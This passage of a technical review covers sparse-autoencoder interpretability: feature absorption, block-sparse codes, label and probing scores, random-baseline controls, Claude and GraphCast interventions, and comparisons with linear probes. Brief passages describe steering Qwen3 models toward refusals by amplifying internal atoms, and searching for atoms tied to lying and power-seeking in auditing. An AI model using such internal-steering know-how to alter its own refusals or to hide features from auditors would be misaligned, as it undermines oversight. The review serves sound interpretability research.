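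Merging can also lower the loss when several children of one parent appear together, as when a text mentions apples, bananas and pears. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers k such children, each with its own part of length α, and a penalty of λ per active atom. Coding every child adds kλ to the loss, while using only the parent's atom adds λ plus a squared error of kα². The parent alone gives the lower loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1). In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the gap between parent and child atoms followed the predicted ordering, including for word families held out for testing.

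Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data. That follows only for SAEs that are already optimal. Tree SAEs had less absorption and explained more variance than TopK SAEs, which suggests that the TopK SAEs were not optimal.

They also checked existing interpretability measures. They reasoned that polysemanticity should fall when an SAE has more active atoms and a larger error, but a popular score based on language-model labels moved opposite to this prediction in 89% of comparisons. The same caution applies to this result, because the theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits on active atoms and error, and ordinary training doesn't search for that SAE.

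### Concepts that lie on a curve

So far, each concept has had one direction, but the days of the week can lie around a circle, so no single atom can represent them all.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at about 51. Four atoms pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every day, but Tuesday then needs two active atoms and has an L1 penalty of 1.41. With one atom per day, each day needs only one active atom and has a penalty of 1. The objective therefore favours seven atoms if the dictionary has room. Each atom is easy to name, but the fact that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday is then represented only in the angles between atoms, not in the coefficients.

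A continuous quantity, such as the time of day represented as a point on a circle, has no natural number of atoms. If only one atom may be active, the squared error halfway between two neighboring atoms is 0.19 with seven evenly spaced atoms and 0.05 with 14. Reducing the reconstruction error therefore favors dividing the circle into ever smaller arcs.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead divides the code into blocks of several coefficients and limits the number of active blocks. A block of two atoms can span the plane of the circle, so the same active block represents every day of the week, and its two coefficients give the day's position on the circle.

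*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with 128 concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spirals, with four present in each input. It matched each concept to one block and scored how much of the concept's variation the block captured. The average score was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single SAE atoms. The single-atom score is bound to be low because one atom can't represent a circle. A fairer comparison is to group an ordinary SAE's atoms after training. The better of two grouping methods scored 0.65 when concepts were independent and 0.59 when they were correlated.

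The test favoured blocks, because the researchers allowed two blocks per concept, set the number of active blocks to the true number of concepts, and made each block large enough for the most complex shape. Nobody knows these numbers for a language model. Blocks also bring back a weakness of narrow codes. Rotating the atoms within a block and adjusting their coefficients to match changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active blocks, so the individual atoms have no fixed meaning. A person has to interpret the shape that the block's coefficients trace out.

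## Whether sparse codes are easier to interpret

Sparse codes are short, which is an obvious advantage for a reader. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) compared sparse coding with a convolutional autoencoder on 1,000 images of charts and graphs. To reconstruct one patch, sparse coding used 5 of its 128 atoms, whereas all 128 of the autoencoder's filters responded. But sparse coding is designed to produce short codes, so the count is not evidence that the five atoms stand for concepts. Kim and colleagues matched some atoms to meanings by eye. Matching by eye is impractical for an SAE with tens of thousands of atoms that no one can look at directly, so researchers have developed tests that language models and simple classifiers can carry out.

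### Labels, probes and interventions

The most common test, which O'Neill and colleagues used to compare encoders, scores a written label for each atom. One copy of a language model writes the label from passages that activate the atom, and a second copy uses only the label to predict where the atom will be active in new passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scores each label by the correlation between predicted and actual coefficients. Versions that take less compute use yes-or-no questions. In "fuzzing", for example, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the atom.

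These scores depend on how hard the test passages are. Suppose an atom is active only on French recipes but is labeled "French text". If the test uses 50 passages that activate the atom and 50 random passages, mostly in English, the label predicts nearly all of them correctly even though it is much too broad.

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of an atom. Given examples with and without the concept, the researcher finds the atom whose average coefficient differs most between the two groups, then trains a simple classifier on that coefficient alone. High accuracy means one atom detects the concept. A more lenient version uses the best five atoms. With a large dictionary, some atoms will match a concept by chance, so the researcher needs to compare the score with a baseline selected from the same number of atoms.

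Both tests use only the coefficients, which the encoder computes, and don't examine the atom itself. Researchers can test the atom through interventions, in which they remove, strengthen or replace its contribution to a network's activation and observe the output. In a standard version called RAVEL, the researcher tries to edit one fact about a subject without disturbing others. For instance, an edit to the activation for "Paris" should make a language model place the city in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5.

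### Early evidence from language models

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied the label test in 2023 to small Pythia models. It compared SAE atoms with single coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to make their coefficients statistically independent), using 150 directions from each method. The SAE atoms scored much higher than the rest in the early layers, but by layer 4 independent components did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead.

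The researchers suggest that atoms in later layers may be more complex, or may be easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Even in an early layer, the labels were far from perfect. The first five atoms in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, had correlations of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Separate evidence came from an intervention on a language model that had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the name of the other person present. The researchers replaced some of the atoms' contributions with those from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how closely the model's predictions matched its predictions for that sentence. Reaching a given match took fewer and smaller edits to SAE atoms than to principal components. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that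 sparsity itself helped. The sparser dictionaries couldn't match the target predictions as closely in the end, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

One atom in the study was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". Other atoms were active instead on the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't", an example of feature splitting.

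It was unclear whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. The team trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the atoms were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

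The researchers compared 100 random atoms from the smallest SAE with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write labels and predict activity. The atoms were significantly more interpretable on average. Most were also new directions, since for 82% of the atoms sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the atom. This is good evidence that atoms are easier to label than neurons, but the comparison didn't include directions chosen in other ways.

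Templeton and colleagues also examined individual atoms, including one that was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to these references in several languages and in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. For four of the atoms they examined, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating passages each fit the atom's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations almost all fit the label, while weaker ones were often only loosely related. The researchers had chosen these atoms for their simple interpretations, so they are not representative. The ratings also don't show whether an atom is active whenever its concept is present, which the researchers found harder to measure. An atom that is inactive on some instances of its concept, for example because of absorption, could therefore still score well.

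Fixing the bridge atom at ten times its maximum coefficient made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another atom was active on many kinds of programming error. Raising its coefficient made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug. A third atom was active on functions that add numbers. Raising its coefficient on a function that multiplied 1 by 2 made the model describe the function as returning a sum and answer 3. These atoms affect the model's behaviour in ways that fit their labels. But the coefficients were far outside their normal range, so the examples don't establish how much the atoms affect the model in ordinary use.

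In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three Qwen3 language models and report steering the models towards refusing requests, harmful or not. They chose candidate atoms that were active often and strongly in a refusal to explain how to hack a computer. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This measures a change in wording, but can't show whether the atom represents harm, apology or something else that refusals share.

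### Tropical cyclones in a weather model

It is easy to write a plausible label for a feature learned from text. Weather models allow a stricter test, because scientists have mapped phenomena such as cyclones independently of any network. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) trains SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting model. GraphCast represents the globe as a graph of 40,962 nodes, each with a 512-dimensional activation. The main SAE has 4,096 atoms, 32 of which are active per node.

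Researchers searched for an atom that represents tropical cyclones, using a dataset in which people had marked cyclones on weather maps. For each atom, they trained a classifier on its coefficient to identify the marked nodes. The best atom had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Only about one node in 10,000 was inside a cyclone, or roughly four nodes at a time, so even a few false alarms lower the score sharply. The atom was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones occur and followed individual storms. However, single neurons are a weak baseline, and a classifier that combined all 512 neurons would be a harder test.

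MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the atom's coefficient in forecasts of Hurricane Ida (2021), multiplying it by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of the 40 steps in a ten-day forecast. The storm grew stronger as the factor increased. It kept roughly the same path and died down over land, except at the highest factor, where it grew without limit. Wind speed and air pressure also changed together in about the way physics requires. This is better evidence than a change in wording, because the altered forecast had to satisfy physical relationships that the researchers had not imposed. They caution that later layers of GraphCast may have corrected an unrealistic change, in which case the atom itself need not contain a full description of a cyclone.

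The SAE also had atoms that followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, even though ice extent is not one of GraphCast's inputs or outputs. The evidence here is only a correlation, and many things vary with the seasons. As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an SAE on a version of GraphCast with random weights. Its atoms also had daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data contain them. But its most active atoms mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained model looked more like weather. Some atoms from the trained model were uninformative, because they followed the layout of GraphCast's grid.

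### SAEs with random parts

These studies mostly compared SAE atoms with neurons or other standard directions. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could get similar scores if part of it stayed random. If it could, the scores would be weak evidence that training had found the network's concepts.

The first experiments used synthetic data, where the true directions are known. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types found almost none of them. In a second version, some of the 3,200 directions were active about once in 16 inputs and others about once in 300,000, with an average of 20 active per input, as before. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%.

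The SAEs mostly found the most common directions. With frequencies spread this way, the top 8% of directions by frequency account for a little over half of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct fairly well while missing nearly all the others. Explained variance did not distinguish an SAE that had found 43% of the directions from one that had found 8%, since both scored 0.71.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on the SynthSAEBench data, in which some concepts are correlated. TopK SAEs again came closest to the true directions, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who designed the benchmark, found that a Matryoshka design was best at detecting the concepts. The two results use different measures, but they suggest that both the training settings and the type of SAE matter.

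Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the second experiment used three baselines, each with a different restriction on training:

- **Frozen decoder.** The atoms are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The atoms start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.
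- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and never change. Training adjusts the threshold for activity and the atoms.

The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same Gemma-2-2B activations. In their main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 for probing with one atom and 0.73 for editing facts with RAVEL, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. For the interpretability test, a language model used each atom's label to predict whether the atom would be active on each of 100 passages. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 200 atoms. Guessing would score 0.5 on the interpretability and probing tests.

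No single baseline produced all of these figures. The table gives averages over three training runs of a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active atoms.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
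| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder was the best of the three at probing but poor at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at editing but fell further behind it at probing. Korznikov and colleagues also tested significance across two language models, three layers and two types of SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore improves the scores, but often only slightly.

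### How random the baselines are

The model with the frozen decoder did well on probing partly because probing measures only which inputs activate each atom, and its encoder was free to learn that. The label test doesn't involve the decoder either. When the encoder was random instead, labels became much less reliable, and only about 30% of atoms scored above 0.7. This fits the 2023 finding that random directions are harder to label than SAE atoms. A good label is therefore evidence about when an atom is active, but hardly any evidence that the network uses the atom's direction.

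The frozen decoder also contained some information about the data. In the version with the best reconstruction, shown in the table, the researchers drew its atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the atoms were more likely to point in directions in which activations vary a lot.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because each atom can turn by up to 37 degrees while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that random atoms have essentially no chance of starting close enough to a given concept to reach a similarity of 0.8 with it. But an atom made of 0.8 times its starting direction and 0.6 times the concept's direction stays within the limit, and its similarity to the concept is about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Five atoms that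 all turned towards the same concept in this way could together reconstruct about 74% of its squared length, because their random parts would partly cancel.

Under a tighter limit, with a required similarity of 0.95, an atom can turn by only 18 degrees and reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a concept. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the probing score was still 0.637 and the editing score 0.681. Atoms can evidently pass these tests while pointing mostly, though not entirely, in arbitrary directions.

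The editing results in other layers and models are less informative than they look, because doing nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51, and every baseline scored at least 0.49. In Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.527, and one baseline scored 0.485 even though its explained variance was zero and its probing score was no better than guessing. The scores are close in these cases because both kinds of SAE failed at editing.

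Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. A trained SAE could have found many real concepts and still score close to the baselines, because the tests also give high scores to less accurate atoms. The experiments don't contradict the interventions on Claude or GraphCast, which showed specific effects for specific atoms, but they do mean that an interpretability score such as 0.90 is hard to judge on its own. The researchers recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing them on each measure separately.

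### Untrained networks and clusters

Another control randomizes the network rather than the SAE. An untrained language model has learned nothing, so if its atoms can be labeled, the labels must reflect the text or the network's design. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 atoms from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Both were well above the near-chance scores of a control in which each token had a new random vector every time it occurred.

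In a network with random weights, a token still has the same starting vector each time it occurs. An SAE can therefore learn an atom for a single word, and the label "the word *because*" is easy to write and predicts the atom's activity well. Random layers need not destroy this structure, since multiplying a vector by a matrix changes the dictionary but not the sparse code, as with compressed measurements. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks might also make their inputs look sparser, but they didn't settle which explanation accounts for the main result.

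They did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the atoms represented more abstract concepts. In random models, atoms tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference because it counts a label for a single word as much as a label for an abstract concept such as sarcasm.

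Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Trained and random versions were easier to tell apart in the smaller Pythia models, and the paper cites earlier work in which label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. In another study it cites, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a network trained on chess games than from one with random weights. Chess positions may be a better control than text, because concepts such as a fork do not correspond to a single symbol. Interventions provide a further check, because a random language model has no learned behaviour that changing an atom could reveal.

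K-means clustering, which amounts to a code with a single active atom, is a baseline for reconstruction. Interpretability researchers informally tested it on Pythia-70M, with as many clusters as an SAE has atoms, and found that it explained roughly 72% to 87% of the variance. Basic SAEs explain a similar share, while better ones often exceed 90%. A similar test on GPT-2 gave about 87% for k-means and 95% for an SAE with 32 active atoms.

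On a quick reading, the clusters looked about as easy to name as SAE atoms, although nobody scored them systematically. So neither fairly high explained variance nor nameable groups establish the superposition hypothesis, under which activations are sums of several concepts. In defence of SAEs, a single cluster can't separate concepts that occur together in one activation. Small language models may also make k-means look better than it is, since many of their activations depend mostly on the current token.

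### Linear probes and prompts

If atoms match concepts, they should help with practical tasks that involve those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on classification in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they trained some classifiers on activations from Gemma-2-9B and others on SAE codes of the same activations. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 atoms whose average coefficients differed most between the two answers.

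Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, improved test results. They used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, first without SAEs and then with them. This avoided the unfair advantage SAEs would get from trying many and reporting only the best result. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs slightly lowered average test performance.

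The researchers expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, because a classifier using a small set of meaningful atoms should be less likely to learn the wrong pattern. On average, SAEs had no meaningful advantage when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They also did not beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training ones, such as by being in another language, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

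The atoms' labels were still somewhat useful. In one task, a classifier detected the phrase "living room" using eight atoms, including one labelled as mentions of living rooms and another labelled as materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the atoms by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked atom raised the classifier's probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one by 0.024 on the altered test data. The improvement on a second task was 0.052. However, when Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find misleading patterns and mislabelled examples in the datasets, simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

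A linear probe can outperform an SAE at detecting a concept even if the SAE's atoms are correct, because the direction that best separates two concepts may not be the direction of either one. Suppose one concept lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.71, 0.71). Projecting onto the first concept's direction gives 0.71 when only the second is present. Projecting onto (0.71, −0.71) gives 0 for the second concept and 0.71 for the first, so it separates the two perfectly, although it would be the wrong atom for either. A probe learns such a direction from labelled examples. An SAE is trained without labels, and its atoms have to reconstruct the activations as well as detect concepts.

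Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes for the 4,096 most common concepts in their synthetic data, where every concept is known and present. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. The gap is therefore not caused by poor labels or by concepts that the network doesn't represent, and they conclude that current SAE designs have a limitation.

Prompting is the obvious alternative to SAEs for changing what a language model writes. Anyone who wants more text about bridges can ask for it without training an SAE or searching through millions of atoms. Korznikov and colleagues cite *AxBench* (2025), a set of steering tests in which, according to its subtitle, "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". They also cite a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE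 research lower priority.

This is a fair objection to using SAEs to control language models, but a weaker one to using interventions to test labels. Changing the addition atom in Claude was informative because the answer changed while the prompt stayed the same, and the change would be just as informative if a written instruction could produce the same mistake. GraphCast also has no equivalent of a written instruction, although one could alter the weather data it receives.

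### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results apply to tasks that begin with a known concept, such as classifying text or steering a model, and needn't discourage people from using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Linear probes can't do this alone because they need examples labelled with the concept, and a prompt has to describe it. An SAE instead produces a list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's decisions, and health researchers for ones that predict patients' outcomes.

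MacMillan and Ouellette found the sea-ice atoms while searching for atoms with a yearly cycle, then compared them with satellite-era records of ice extent. They didn't have to guess beforehand that GraphCast might represent ice. An SAE with many meaningless atoms can still be useful for this kind of discovery, as long as the researcher tests each promising candidate on new data or with an intervention. The random baselines are also less damaging here. A high average score can't validate a whole dictionary, but a researcher who uses the dictionary as a source of hypotheses doesn't need to validate all of it.

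Missing concepts are a more serious problem for discovery than meaningless atoms. In the synthetic data with varied frequencies, SAEs found mostly the common directions, and rare concepts are often the ones an auditor is least likely to think of. Templeton and colleagues similarly found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries in Claude 3 Sonnet. A model may still represent deception or bias even if a search finds no atom for it. Finding such an atom also doesn't show that the model behaves that way. Templeton and colleagues found atoms related to lying and power-seeking, but they warn against reading too much into them, because a model can represent lies without telling any, for instance when it processes a novel about a liar.
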